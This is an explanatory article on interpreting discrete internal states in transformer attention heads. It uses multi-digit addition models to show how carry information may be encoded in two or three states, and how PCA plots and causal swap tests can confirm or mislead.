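# Interpreting discrete internal states in transformer attention heads using low-dimensional projections

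## Attention heads, their outputs and what counts as a discrete state

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from one place in a text to another, and each time it runs it produces a vector, which is a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nobody can interpret such a list by reading it, but researchers can reduce the vectors from many inputs to two numbers each and plot them as dots. Sometimes the dots fall into a few separate groups, which suggests that the head's output encodes something with only two or three possible values.

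Some of the clearest plots come from multi-digit addition. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) plotted the outputs of individual heads in a small transformer that adds five-digit numbers, with one dot for each problem, such as 12345 + 67890. For several heads, the dots formed three groups. They coloured each dot by the sum of one particular pair of digits, and the colours closely matched the groups. One group held pairs that sum to 8 or less, another held pairs that sum to 10 or more, and a smaller group held pairs that sum to exactly 9, where the carry depends on the digits further right.

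The plot alone cannot establish that the head signals "no carry", "carry" or "not yet known" to the rest of the model. That conclusion also requires some knowledge of what a head's output is, and a definition of "state" strict enough that the claim could turn out to be false.

### From tokens to a head output

A transformer works on units of text called tokens, which in language models are often words or parts of words. Quirke and colleagues made every digit and symbol its own token, so the question 12345+67890= takes up twelve tokens and the answer, 080235, six more. Their model produces the answer one token at a time from left to right. This order is awkward for addition because the leading digit can depend on a carry that starts in the rightmost column.

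The model first converts each token into a vector of *d* numbers. These vectors pass through a series of layers, each with two parts, a set of attention heads that run in parallel and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes new vectors and adds them to the existing ones. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Its width *d* is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones.

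The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product back at the same position. Only the attention heads carry anything between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the output of one head at position *i* is

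$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream vector that the layer receives at position *j*. The sum runs over position *i* and all earlier positions, because this kind of model cannot use later tokens. The matrix $W_V$ reduces $x_j$ from *d* numbers to a much smaller number, $d_h$, often 64 or 128, and $W_O$ expands the result back to *d* numbers so that the model can add it to the residual stream. The attention weight $a_{ij}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much position *j* contributes.

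Two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The dot product scores how well position *j* matches position *i*, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A head has four learned matrices. The query, key and value matrices read from the residual stream, as *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) puts it, and the output matrix writes back into it. These matrices stay fixed after training, while the attention weights change with every input.

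A head produces a separate output at each token position, and those outputs can serve different purposes. Quirke and colleagues therefore analyse a model in terms of nodes, where a node is one attention head or one MLP at one token position. P9.L0.H1 is head 1 in layer 0 at position 9, and P9.L0.MLP is the MLP in the same layer at the same position. All the counts start at zero. In 12345+67890=, position 3 holds the 4, the tens digit of the first number, and position 9 holds the 9, the tens digit of the second. Position 9 is so the first position where a head can access both tens digits, and P9.L0.H1 is one of the nodes whose plot shows three groups, sorted by the sum of those two digits.

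With some invented weights the formula becomes concrete. If P9.L0.H1 gave each tens digit a weight of 0.5 and every other token a weight of 0, its output would be

$$0.5\,x_3 W_V W_O + 0.5\,x_9 W_V W_O$$

or the average of two vectors, one belonging to the 4 and one to the 9.

Textbook presentations of the transformer slightly obscure each head's contribution because they stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same total, so each head has its own well-defined contribution and the layer adds them up. (They also leave out constant bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply before each layer.) A program can copy out a head's contribution while the model runs. Each question yields one vector of length *d*, so a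 thousand questions yield a table with a thousand rows.

The individual coordinates of a head's output have little meaning on their own. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that anyone can plot a head's attention weights to see which tokens they favour, but the value vector the head moves is dense, and its coordinates have no reason to match concepts a human can name. Elhage and colleagues give a deeper reason, which applies to the whole residual stream. One could rotate the entire space and adjust every matrix to match without changing the model's behaviour. The 17th number in a head's output therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotation does preserve the distances between outputs and any groups they form, so researchers look for structure in the whole set of points. They plot these points using a projection such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions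 in which the points vary most.

### When a group of dots counts as a state

Groups are easy to find in a plot. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool from Anthropic for inspecting attention heads, run PCA on every head as a first check, but they use it to generate hypotheses, not to test them. They worry that a projection shows where activations vary, and activations can vary greatly in ways that don't affect anything later in the model. A distinction that matters can also lie in directions the projection discards.

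A usable definition of a discrete state therefore has to cover effects as well as appearances. It has three parts:

1. **Grouping.** The head's outputs fall into separate groups, and the value of some variable, such as the carry, determines which group an output belongs to.
2. **Interchangeability.** Replacing an output with another from the same group leaves the model's answer unchanged.
3. **Predicted change.** Replacing an output with one from a different group changes the answer to what the variable's new value implies.

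*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes an example using addition. A language model receives 17+25, where the units digits produce a carry and the right answer is 42. The researcher also runs the model on 30+47, where they produce no carry, and copies the part of the internal vector thought to hold the carry from the second run into the first. If that part does hold the carry, the model should now answer 32, not 77 (the answer to 30+47) or nonsense. A swap that merely breaks the model shows only that the location matters, which is a much weaker finding.

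A researcher can check interchangeability on the same question. The units digits in 18+36 also produce a carry, so a vector transplanted from that sum should leave the answer at 42. If the answer came out as 44 instead, the vector would contain the units digit of the donor sum (8 + 6 = 14) as well as the carry. A few directions of the vector might still hold a clean two-valued state, but the researcher would have to find those directions and swap them alone.

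The definition draws heavily on philosophy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for something inside a system to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can misrepresent the property. The transplant relies on the last condition. After the swap, the vector indicates "no carry" on a question that has one, and the model gives exactly the wrong answer that this mistake would produce. Interchangeability corresponds to another of their ideas, that a good high-level description ignores some low-level distinctions in a causally consistent way. Here, it ignores whether a carry came from 7 + 5 or from 8 + 6.

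Real networks seldom satisfy all this perfectly. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that matches a simple algorithm on all but a few inputs, and ask whether to describe it as running the simple algorithm with some errors or a more complicated algorithm that fits exactly. They lean towards allowing the simple description, since it may predict more, but they do not claim a proof. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high success rate on swaps supports the proposed match on the pairs of inputs tested but does not establish that the match is exact. The choice of test questions therefore matters for head outputs, because a set of easy sums may never use the value that distinguishes one interpretation from another.

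### Two states, three states or a gradient

Three kinds of encoding recur in work on the carry. In a two-state encoding, the head output takes two distinguishable values, carry and no carry. A three-state encoding adds a value for digit pairs that sum to 9. In a graded encoding, the output has no separate states and varies steadily with the digit sum, which ranges from 0 (for 0 + 0) to 18 (for 9 + 9).

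| Digit sum | Two-state | Three-state | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | left end | left end | a ninth of the way along |
| 8 | left end | left end | just left of the middle |
| 9 | left end | middle | middle |
| 10 | right end | right end | just right of the middle |
| 17 | right end | right end | near the right end |

The distances between points help distinguish a graded output from one with three states. In the graded case, 8, 9 and 10 lie next to each other, while 2 and 8 are far apart. With three states, 2 and 8 land on the same spot and there is a jump from 8 to 9. In real plots, the groups have some width and need not lie in a line. Quirke and colleagues report that the three groups look different from one trained model to the next, even where the interpretation is the same.

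*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* similarly distinguishes binary features from continuous ones, and suggests that "bimodal" is often a better word than "binary" because very few inputs are ambiguous, even if the underlying numbers vary a little. Three states do not require three dimensions, since the glossary also notes that several values can share one direction, with 0.4 meaning one thing, 0.6 another and 1.0 a third.

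A graded encoding is a serious alternative to the discrete readings because it could produce the same behaviour. If a head passed on the digit sum as a steadily rising quantity, a later MLP could apply a threshold between 9 and 10 to recover the carry. Swapping a sum of 12 for a sum of 17 would then leave the carry unchanged, and swapping 12 for 5 would remove it. The model would pass the tests for interchangeability and predicted change even though the head had no discrete state. Only the gaps between groups distinguish the two cases, so the definition has to include grouping. Colouring points by digit sum is not evidence of gaps, because a smooth gradient split into three colours would also show three bands.

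### Why small arithmetic models are the test case

Large language models are the systems people most want to understand, but wrong interpretations of them are hard to detect. Luger and colleagues describe an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, that seems to pick out content the model is about to repeat. Every example they examined fitted this interpretation, but they remained unconvinced, partly because they could not state it precisely enough to test it on new text.

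Addition avoids that difficulty because every question has one right answer and the carry is precisely defined. Each column has only a hundred possible digit pairs, so a researcher can list in advance which group each pair belongs to. The hard cases are also known in advance. A carry can run through several columns, as in 44444 + 55556 = 100000, where the first answer digit depends on the last pair of digits. An earlier one-layer model by Quirke and Barez got about 99% of five-digit sums right but failed on cases of this type, including 77778 + 22222. Random training questions rarely contain long chains of carries, so Quirke and colleagues added more questions that do and wrote separate test questions to cover them.

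The models' small size also helps. The five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues studied most closely has two layers with three heads each, answers more than 99.999% of questions correctly, and relies on 36 nodes. They could disable these nodes one at a time and see which answer digits the model then got wrong.

All of this let the researchers catch their own mistakes. An early hypothesis was that the model stores the full sum of each digit pair, a value from 0 to 18, and has worked out every answer digit by the time it reaches the equals sign. They called this scheme "feasible, elegant and compact", and it would have produced correct answers. But their experiments showed the model still adding digit pairs after the equals sign, as it produced each answer digit, which would be unnecessary if it had already worked out the answer. They replaced the hypothesis with an account centred on a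 three-valued carry.

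## Which states multi-digit addition requires

A researcher can derive the three-valued carry from arithmetic alone, and it is better to do so before examining the model. Each question adds two five-digit numbers and so contains ten digits, which means that a researcher who plots first and sees three groups can probably find some property of the questions that happens to have three values. Starting from the arithmetic gives a short list of candidate properties, each with a definite prediction about which questions should group together, so the plot can contradict them.

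### Why the first digit is the hard one

The addition model writes its answer from left to right, so it must predict the leading digit first, at the equals sign. In a five-digit sum, that digit is the carry out of the leftmost column, either 0 or 1.

The leftmost column alone usually determines whether there is a carry into the leading digit of the answer. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 sum to 8 or less and never produce a carry, while another 45 sum to 10 or more and always produce one. The other ten pairs (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on) sum to 9 and produce a carry only if they receive one from the column to the right. If that column also sums to 9, the result depends on the next column to the right. With random numbers, the model needs the second column a tenth of the time, the third a hundredth of the time, and the units column once in 10,000 questions. It could ignore the last two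 columns and still nearly always get the leading digit right.

A reliable summary of a column needs three states, because a pair of digits can affect the carry in only three ways. A sum of 8 or less never produces a carry, a sum of 10 or more always does, and a sum of 9 does only if there is an incoming carry. No further detail about the sum affects the carry.

The states required also depend on the order in which the model processes digits. At position 8 of 12345+67890=, the model has read both hundreds digits but not the tens or units digit of the second number, so a node there can't include the carry from the tens column in its calculation. If the node records the carry out of the hundreds column, it needs a third value for digits that sum to 9, because they produce a carry only when one arrives from the tens column. A model that wrote the units digit first could compute each carry before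 using it, and would need only two values, carry and no carry.

Designers of electronic adding circuits solved the same problem with a classical method that was already fifty years old when Draper, Kutin and colleagues described it in *A Logarithmic-Depth Quantum Carry-Lookahead Adder* (2008). Each column has one of three carry statuses: "kill", "propagate" or "generate". Their circuits work in binary, where a column propagates a carry if its two digits sum to 1; in base 10, the digits must sum to 9.

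### The quantities, and a worked sum

Quirke and colleagues describe each column with a few simple quantities. They number the columns from the right, starting at 0, so $D_0$ and $D'_0$ are the units digits of the two numbers and $A_0$ is the units digit of the answer. The first quantity, SA, is the digit that the column would show if no carry came in:

$$SA_n = (D_n + D'_n) \bmod 10$$

SC is the carry that the column produces by itself. It is 1 when the two digits sum to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.

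ST is the three-valued version, in which U stands for "undecided":

$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8 \\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9 \\ 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

A rule called TriAdd combines the values of two neighbouring columns, with the higher column written first. It keeps the higher column's value unless that value is U, in which case it takes the lower column's. TriAdd(1, 0) is therefore 1, while TriAdd(U, 0) is 0.

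Applying this rule from the units column upwards gives SV, the true carry out of each column, which is always 0 or 1:

$$SV_0 = SC_0, \qquad SV_n = \text{TriAdd}(ST_n, SV_{n-1})$$

Each answer digit above the units is then $(SA_n + SV_{n-1}) \bmod 10$, and the leading digit is the SV of the highest column. (TriAdd has this form in the 2026 version of the paper. Earlier versions print a different rule, and in the 2025 version the table for it contradicts the equation.)

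The sum 555 + 448 = 1003 uses all of these quantities:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| SA | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| SC | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ST | U | U | 1 |
| SV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The units digits sum to 13, so that column gives 3 and carries 1. The tens digits sum to 9. Their ST is U, so TriAdd uses the carry from the units, and the tens column becomes 9 + 1 = 10, which gives 0 and carries 1. The same happens in the hundreds. The carry out of the hundreds column is the leading 1 of the answer. The model has to write this digit first, even though only the units column produces a carry by itself.

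The calculation can start from any column. Draper and colleagues point out that their rule for combining carry statuses, which matches TriAdd, is associative, so neighbouring columns can merge in any grouping with the same result. In 555 + 448, a model could merge the hundreds and tens into a single U while it is still processing the question, then replace the U with 1 once it reaches the units. This suits a transformer, which has too few layers to work through a long chain of sequential steps.

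### A model that could see only three columns

The one-layer model that failed on long chains of carries has three heads. All its useful computation happens in six steps, one for each answer digit, beginning at the equals sign. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) disabled the model's internal vectors at earlier positions and found that its answers were no worse.

To write the thousands digit, the model uses three heads, which read the thousands, hundreds and tens pairs respectively. According to Quirke and Barez, the thousands head supplies SA and the tens head supplies SC. The hundreds head supplies both SC and SS, which is 1 if the digits sum to exactly 9 and 0 otherwise. SC and SS can never both be 1, so this head's output has three possible values, and Quirke and Barez call it "tri-state". The MLP then maps each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations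 to an answer digit.

The evidence is strong for the SA head's role but weaker for the other two. Replacing the SA head's output with its average raised the loss, a measure of error, from 0.05 to 3.7 on questions with no carries, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. These results give little evidence of how many values the other two heads encode, and Quirke and Barez note that they did not test the 60-way lookup experimentally.

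The account explains the model's mistakes. Three heads each read one pair of digits, so the MLP receives information from only three columns. If the digits in the lowest of these columns sum to 9, the model treats that column as producing no carry, even if a carry is coming from further right. The model can handle 45 + 55, but it has high loss on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two columns that sum to 9.

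Quirke and colleagues illustrate the failure with 555 + 446. The right answer is 1001, but they give the model's answer as 0901, which is what SA and SC alone would produce. The units column carries into the tens, which become 0, but the tens digits sum to only 9, so their SC is 0 and the hundreds digit stays at 9. The pseudocode that Quirke and Barez published also checks for a column that sums to 9 when the column to its right produces a carry. This corrects the hundreds digit but not the leading one, giving 0001, so the 0901 example probably simplifies what the model does.

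The error rates also suggest that the model uses more than SA and SC. With only those two, it would get 17.4% of random five-digit sums wrong, but it is right about 99% of the time. The pseudocode, applied to all six answer digits, fails only when a column summing to 10 or more has two columns summing to 9 immediately to its left. The chance of that pattern at a given place is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%. It can start in the units, tens or hundreds column, but can occur only once per sum, so the total is 1.35%. Quirke and colleagues later retrained a one-layer model and counted 12,621 errors per million questions, or 1.26%. The agreement is encouraging but not decisive, because their test questions may not have been uniformly random.

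In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same limit in their own one-layer model. Each head concentrated on only three adjacent digits, which they judged too few for a cascading carry. Learning was also much noisier on questions where a column both receives a carry and passes one on. Their formula for an answer digit has the same limit, since it includes only that column and the two below it.

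Some larger models look ahead even less. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested small open language models from 2023 and 2024 on three-digit sums. Two of them, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, write one digit at a time. As these two models produced the hundreds digit, a simple classifier trained on their internal vectors recovered the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues proposed that the models look only one column ahead and guess when that column sums to 9. For example, the tens digits in 147 + 255 sum to 9, so the model would have to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

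Baeumel and colleagues checked this with five sets of 100 questions. Both models did well on the first digit when the tens digits summed to anything except 9, and struggled when they summed to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. This is good evidence that 9 is the hard case in models not designed for arithmetic. The overall accuracy figures fit the one-column strategy less well. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that this strategy would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to what they measured, but they treated all 19 possible digit sums as equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, more than for any other sum, so guessing on the 9s would give only about 95%. Gemma scored 97% to 98%, so it seems to do somewhat better than guess.

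### What a head might encode instead

A model that needs three-valued information about a column can split it across several heads. A plot could therefore show any of several other encodings, each with a different arrangement of digit pairs.

| What the model encodes | Groups a plot should show | Enough to resolve a cascade? |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 0–9 and 10–18 | No |
| "Sum is 9 or more" | 0–8 and 9–18 | No |
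| SS ("sum is exactly 9") | 9 and everything else | No |
| SC in one head, SS in another | Two groups in each head, with different members | Yes, together |
| ST | 0–8, 9 and 10–18 | Yes |
| Full digit sum | Up to 19 groups, or a steady gradient | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in where the 9s appear. A set of test questions with few 9s could not distinguish them from each other or from ST.

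An SS head would put 2 + 3 and 8 + 7 in the same group, although only 8 + 7 produces a carry. SS is still useful alongside SC. If SC is 1, the column produces a carry. If SS is 1, the column passes on any incoming carry. If both are 0, there is no carry out. Two heads with two states each therefore provide the same information as one head with ST. Draper and colleagues use this code in their circuits, with one bit for "propagate" and another for "generate". If a model worked this way, a researcher could examine every head, find none with three groups, and wrongly conclude that the model could not represent an undecided carry.

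"Sum is 9 or more" can also work alongside SC. For binary circuits, *Comparing ternary and binary adders and multipliers* (2019) gives two acceptable definitions of "propagate": exactly one of the two digits is 1, or at least one of them is. The definitions differ only when both digits are 1, and the column then generates a carry anyway, so either gives the right result. In base 10, the looser definition corresponds to a sum of 9 or more. Two heads could therefore split the digit sums at neighbouring thresholds, one between 8 and 9 and the other between 9 and 10, with only sums of 9 between them.

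The full digit sum determines both ST and SA. The pairs 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 have the same ST but different sums, so a head that holds the full sum should distinguish them, while a head that holds only ST should not.

### The two hypotheses that Quirke and colleagues dropped

Quirke and colleagues did not start with ST. Their first hypothesis for the two-layer model was that it used SA, SC and SS, as the one-layer model did, but began work at earlier token positions and so handled the 9s more accurately. For a three-digit sum, the leading digit would then be

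$$SC_2 \ \text{or}\ (SS_2 \ \text{and}\ SC_1) \ \text{or}\ (SS_2 \ \text{and}\ SS_1 \ \text{and}\ SC_0)$$

There is one term for each column where the carry could start. A five-digit sum has five terms, and the longest involves all five columns. The formula is correct, but Quirke and colleagues thought the model had too few useful nodes between positions 8 and 11 to compute it by the time it had to write the leading digit. They describe this as an intuition, and abandoned the hypothesis.

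Their argument is a stronger objection to the long formula than to SC and SS. The same calculation has a compact form, $SV_n = SC_n \ \text{or}\ (SS_n \ \text{and}\ SV_{n-1})$, which takes one short step per column, as TriAdd does. Draper and colleagues build their circuits from the same rule. A shortage of nodes therefore doesn't rule out a model that holds SC and SS in separate heads, and settling the question requires examining the heads.

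The second hypothesis was that the model stores full digit sums and finishes adding them by the equals sign. The experiments contradicted only the timing, since they found additions after the equals sign. A model could still store full sums for some columns early and compute each answer digit late. Ruling that out requires checking whether a head distinguishes sums such as 3 and 7, either in a plot or by swapping its outputs.

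In the third hypothesis, the model records only ST, which is all the information it needs about each carry. Quirke and colleagues wrote this algorithm in Python and ran a million additions without an error. This confirmed that the steps they had assigned to the model's nodes were enough to produce correct answers, but not that the trained model takes those steps.

### Where the number of states changes

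The units column needs only two states instead of three because no lower column can carry into it. A sum of 9 there means no carry, so 4 + 5 has the same state as 2 + 3, and SC alone is sufficient. Similarly, in the circuits of Draper and colleagues, a stretch of columns that includes the lowest one never has the status "propagate".

A researcher who expected three groups everywhere could thus mistake a working units head for a failed one. The exception also helps explain an unclear result from Quirke and colleagues, who could not tell whether the plots for nodes P10.L0.H1 and P15.L0.H1 showed two states or three. Both nodes deal with the units pair, where three states would do no harm if a later part of the model treats U as 0.

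Two states can also appear in higher columns if the model has already resolved the carry. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) studies two-layer models that process the whole question at once rather than from left to right. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. The attention heads in the second layer then determine which positions need a carried one, and the final MLP adds it. Each position either needs a carried one or doesn't, so a plot of the second layer that shows two groups would not be evidence against a three-valued carry in the first.

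Subtraction works similarly. A column must borrow from its left neighbour if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, and never borrows if the upper digit is larger. If the digits are equal, the column borrows only if the column to its right does, so equal digits in the units column mean no borrow. In 503 − 204, the tens digits are both 0 and the units column has to borrow, so the tens column must borrow as well, and the answer is 299. Quirke and colleagues define a three-valued borrow along these lines, with the roles of "smaller" and "larger" reversed when the answer is negative. As in addition, ten of the hundred possible digit pairs leave the column undecided.

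Other tasks need more states. When a model adds four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and Baeumel and colleagues list nine column sums for which the outgoing carry depends on the incoming one: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. The dependence is different for each of these sums, so a complete summary of a column needs 13 states, nine for these sums and four for the carry values that other sums fix regardless of the incoming carry. In multiplication the carry can take many more values. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that the internal vectors of a multiplication model form clear rings in the middle columns, where the incoming carry has a wide range. In the lowest three columns, where it takes only a few values, the plots show arcs or partial shapes.

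## Recording a head's output and projecting it to two dimensions

Each encoding in the previous section predicts a different grouping of the hundred digit pairs. To see which grouping a head produces, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records the head's output for each, and reduces each output to two coordinates. The reduction is standard and takes a few lines of code. Choosing the head, vector and questions needs more care, because a poor choice can create false groups or hide real ones.

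### Choosing a head and a position

Even a small model has many nodes to examine. A five-digit addition model with two layers of three heads has 152, and it keeps 94% of its accuracy with only 48 of them working.

Attention weights narrow the search. A first-layer head that records something about the tens column has to receive information from both tens digits, so it should attend to those two tokens. The researcher can narrow the search further by ablating a node, which means replacing its output with its average over many questions, and checking which answer digits go wrong. In one five-digit model, ablating P9.L0.H1 damaged only the leading digit. A head that attends to the tens digits but affects only the leading digit can't be supplying the tens digit of the answer, so the obvious candidate for what it holds is a carry.

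Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) automated this search and ran it on 46 models in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, another version of their addition study. Their program keeps a node as a candidate if it attends to the right digits, is at a position where those digits are available, comes before any node that uses its result, and shows the expected structure, such as three groups under PCA. The program then ablates each candidate to confirm the effect.

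Searching for nodes whose PCA plots show three groups is a sensible way to find carry nodes, but it weakens the plots as evidence. Quirke and colleagues report that the three groups are always present, which is less surprising if the search excludes nodes without them. A fairer test would choose nodes by attention and ablation alone, then count how many show three groups. Quirke and colleagues rate their confidence in the PCA evidence as "medium", below their rating for ablation.

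Ablating one node at a time also misses redundant nodes. When a six-digit model trained on both addition and subtraction kept only the nodes that ablation had identified, it retained about half its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. Restoring roughly ten more heads raised accuracy to at least 94%, although each made almost no difference alone. A head that attends to the right digits is therefore worth plotting even if ablating it has no effect.

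Two heads at the same position sometimes share a task. The model adds their outputs, so the researcher can plot the sum. This helps if one head holds SC and the other holds SS, since neither head's plot alone would show three groups. The sum of their outputs takes three values, one for digit sums up to 8, one for 9 and one for 10 or more, so its plot can show all three groups.

### Choosing which vector to record

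Groups among a head's queries or keys would show how the head selects tokens but not what it outputs. Each of its value vectors, $x_j W_V$, describes only one token.

In the first layer, a value can't encode a carry. The value at position 3 depends only on the digit there, so it can be one of at most ten vectors. Information about a pair of digits first appears in the weighted sum over positions.

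A researcher can record the head's weighted sum of value vectors before or after the head multiplies it by $W_O$. The vector after $W_O$ has more entries but no extra information, because the matrix is fixed, and the vector can still vary in at most $d_h$ directions. But $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, and PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, so a difference that dominates the plot before $W_O$ can almost disappear after it. Later layers receive the vector after $W_O$, so that is the one to use for studying what the head writes.

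Each plot should also contain vectors from only one node. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) reports that, in projections of internal vectors from GPT-2 and LLaMa models, attention outputs and MLP outputs separate clearly across the middle layers. A plot that pooled the two would show two groups unrelated to a carry.

### Choosing the questions

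The questions should cover all hundred digit pairs in the column under study, while the digits in the other columns vary at random.

Leaving out some sums can easily produce false groups. Suppose a researcher tests a head on sums of 2, 9 and 16, with hundreds of questions for each. If the head's output rises steadily with the sum, it will form three tight, widely separated groups. Testing every sum from 0 to 18 would instead produce nineteen evenly spaced steps, which a little noise would blur into a band. Sums of 8, 9 and 10 are essential because a three-state head should show gaps between them.

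Keeping the other digits fixed causes a different error. If a researcher studying the tens column always uses 2 + 3 in the units, no carry reaches the tens. A head that holds the resolved carry, SV, would then group sums of 9 with the lower sums, just as a head that holds SC would. With 7 + 8 in the units, the SV head would group them with the higher sums. Writing one template for each state, with different digits in the other columns, is even riskier because any head that responds to those columns will appear to separate the states.

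Training questions can contain a subtler version of this problem. Quirke and colleagues built 60% of theirs around difficult cases, including cascades made by choosing a random set of columns and making each sum to 9. In these questions, a sum of 9 in the tens column makes a sum of 9 in the hundreds column more likely. If a researcher reused them for a plot, a head that responds only to the hundreds column could seem to respond to sums of 9 in the tens.

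The program then runs the model on the questions and records the vector from the chosen node. At positions after the equals sign, the input also includes the answer digits written so far. A head there might simply copy a carry that is already visible in the answer, such as a leading 1.

If a first-layer head attends only to the two tens digits, its output depends only on that pair, so even thousands of questions produce at most a hundred distinct points. Ten of the pairs sum to 9, and they produce at most ten points, or five if the head treats 0 + 9 and 9 + 0 alike. Any blur around these points comes from attention to other tokens.

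### Computing the principal components

The recorded outputs $h_1, \dots, h_n$ form a table with one row of *d* numbers per question. The researcher first finds the average row and subtracts it from every row, which is called centring. The centred rows give the covariance matrix:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar h)^{\top}(h_i - \bar h)$$

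*C* is a *d* × *d* matrix. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate, and each off-diagonal entry measures how two coordinates vary together. A head may add the same large vector on every question. Without centring, the first axis might point mostly towards that vector.

The principal components are the eigenvectors of *C*, the directions that *C* stretches without turning:

$$C v_k = \lambda_k v_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$$

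Each $v_k$ has length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along it. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, give an equivalent definition. The first component is the direction that captures the most variance, and each later one captures the most remaining variance at right angles to those before it. The explained variance ratio is a component's share of the total:

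$$\text{EVR}_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_{j} \lambda_j}$$

Question *i* then appears in the plot at

$$\big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v_1,\ (h_i - \bar h)\cdot v_2\big)$$

An eigenvector can point either way along its line, so it means nothing whether a group lands on the left or the right.

A high explained variance ratio can simply reflect differences in vector length. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) ran PCA on residual stream vectors from Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, and found a layer where the first component held 92.2% of the variance. That component tracked vector length almost perfectly, and when Lee rescaled every vector to the same length, its share fell to 26.1%. The same check works for head outputs, but a head might signal a carry by writing a large vector and no carry by writing almost nothing, in which case rescaling would remove the signal.

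The ratios also don't describe the shape of the data. Dyer and Kording show three data sets with the same principal components: a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a drawing of a dinosaur. To find out whether the data form groups, the researcher has to look at the plotted dots.

The last step is to colour each dot by the hypothesised state, such as the ST of the tens column. Recolouring the same plot by the exact digit sum, by SA, by each digit and by the ST of neighbouring columns is a useful check, because a group that matches one of these better may have nothing to do with the carry. Some patterns are only visible under the right labels. *Learning to grok* (2024), which studies transformers trained on modular arithmetic, reports circles in the PCA of a head's outputs when the points are labelled using the logarithms of the inputs.

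### How random questions can hide the third state

A column is undecided in only a tenth of random questions, so that state has little influence on the principal components.

Suppose that a head has three states and that its average outputs, in suitable coordinates, lie at (−1, 0) for no carry, (0, 1) for undecided and (1, 0) for carry. They form a triangle with the 9s at the top. Let *p* be the share of questions where the column sums to 9, and divide the rest equally between the other two states. The horizontal coordinate is −1 or 1 except on the 9s, where it is 0, so its variance is $1 - p$. The vertical coordinate is 1 on the 9s and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1 - p)$. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, which makes them the principal components, and the second one's share of the variance between states is

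$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p) + p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

With random questions, *p* is 0.1 and the share is about 9%. With equal numbers of questions per state, *p* is a third and the share is 25%.

| | Random questions | Equal numbers per state |
|---|---|---|
| No carry, undecided, carry | 45%, 10%, 45% | a third each |
| Variance along the first axis | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Variance along the second axis | 0.09 | 0.22 |
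| Second axis's share | 9% | 25% |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 1 | 2 |

The fifth row uses a common measure of how many directions a head uses. The guide *E06 — PCA Dimensionality* counts the components needed to reach 90% of the variance. By this count, the head is one-dimensional on random questions and two-dimensional on balanced ones. The guide's smoother measure, the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, rises from 1.2 to 1.6 between the same two sets. Since the head is the same in both cases, these figures depend on the questions as well as the head, and they mean little unless the researcher also gives the mix of questions.

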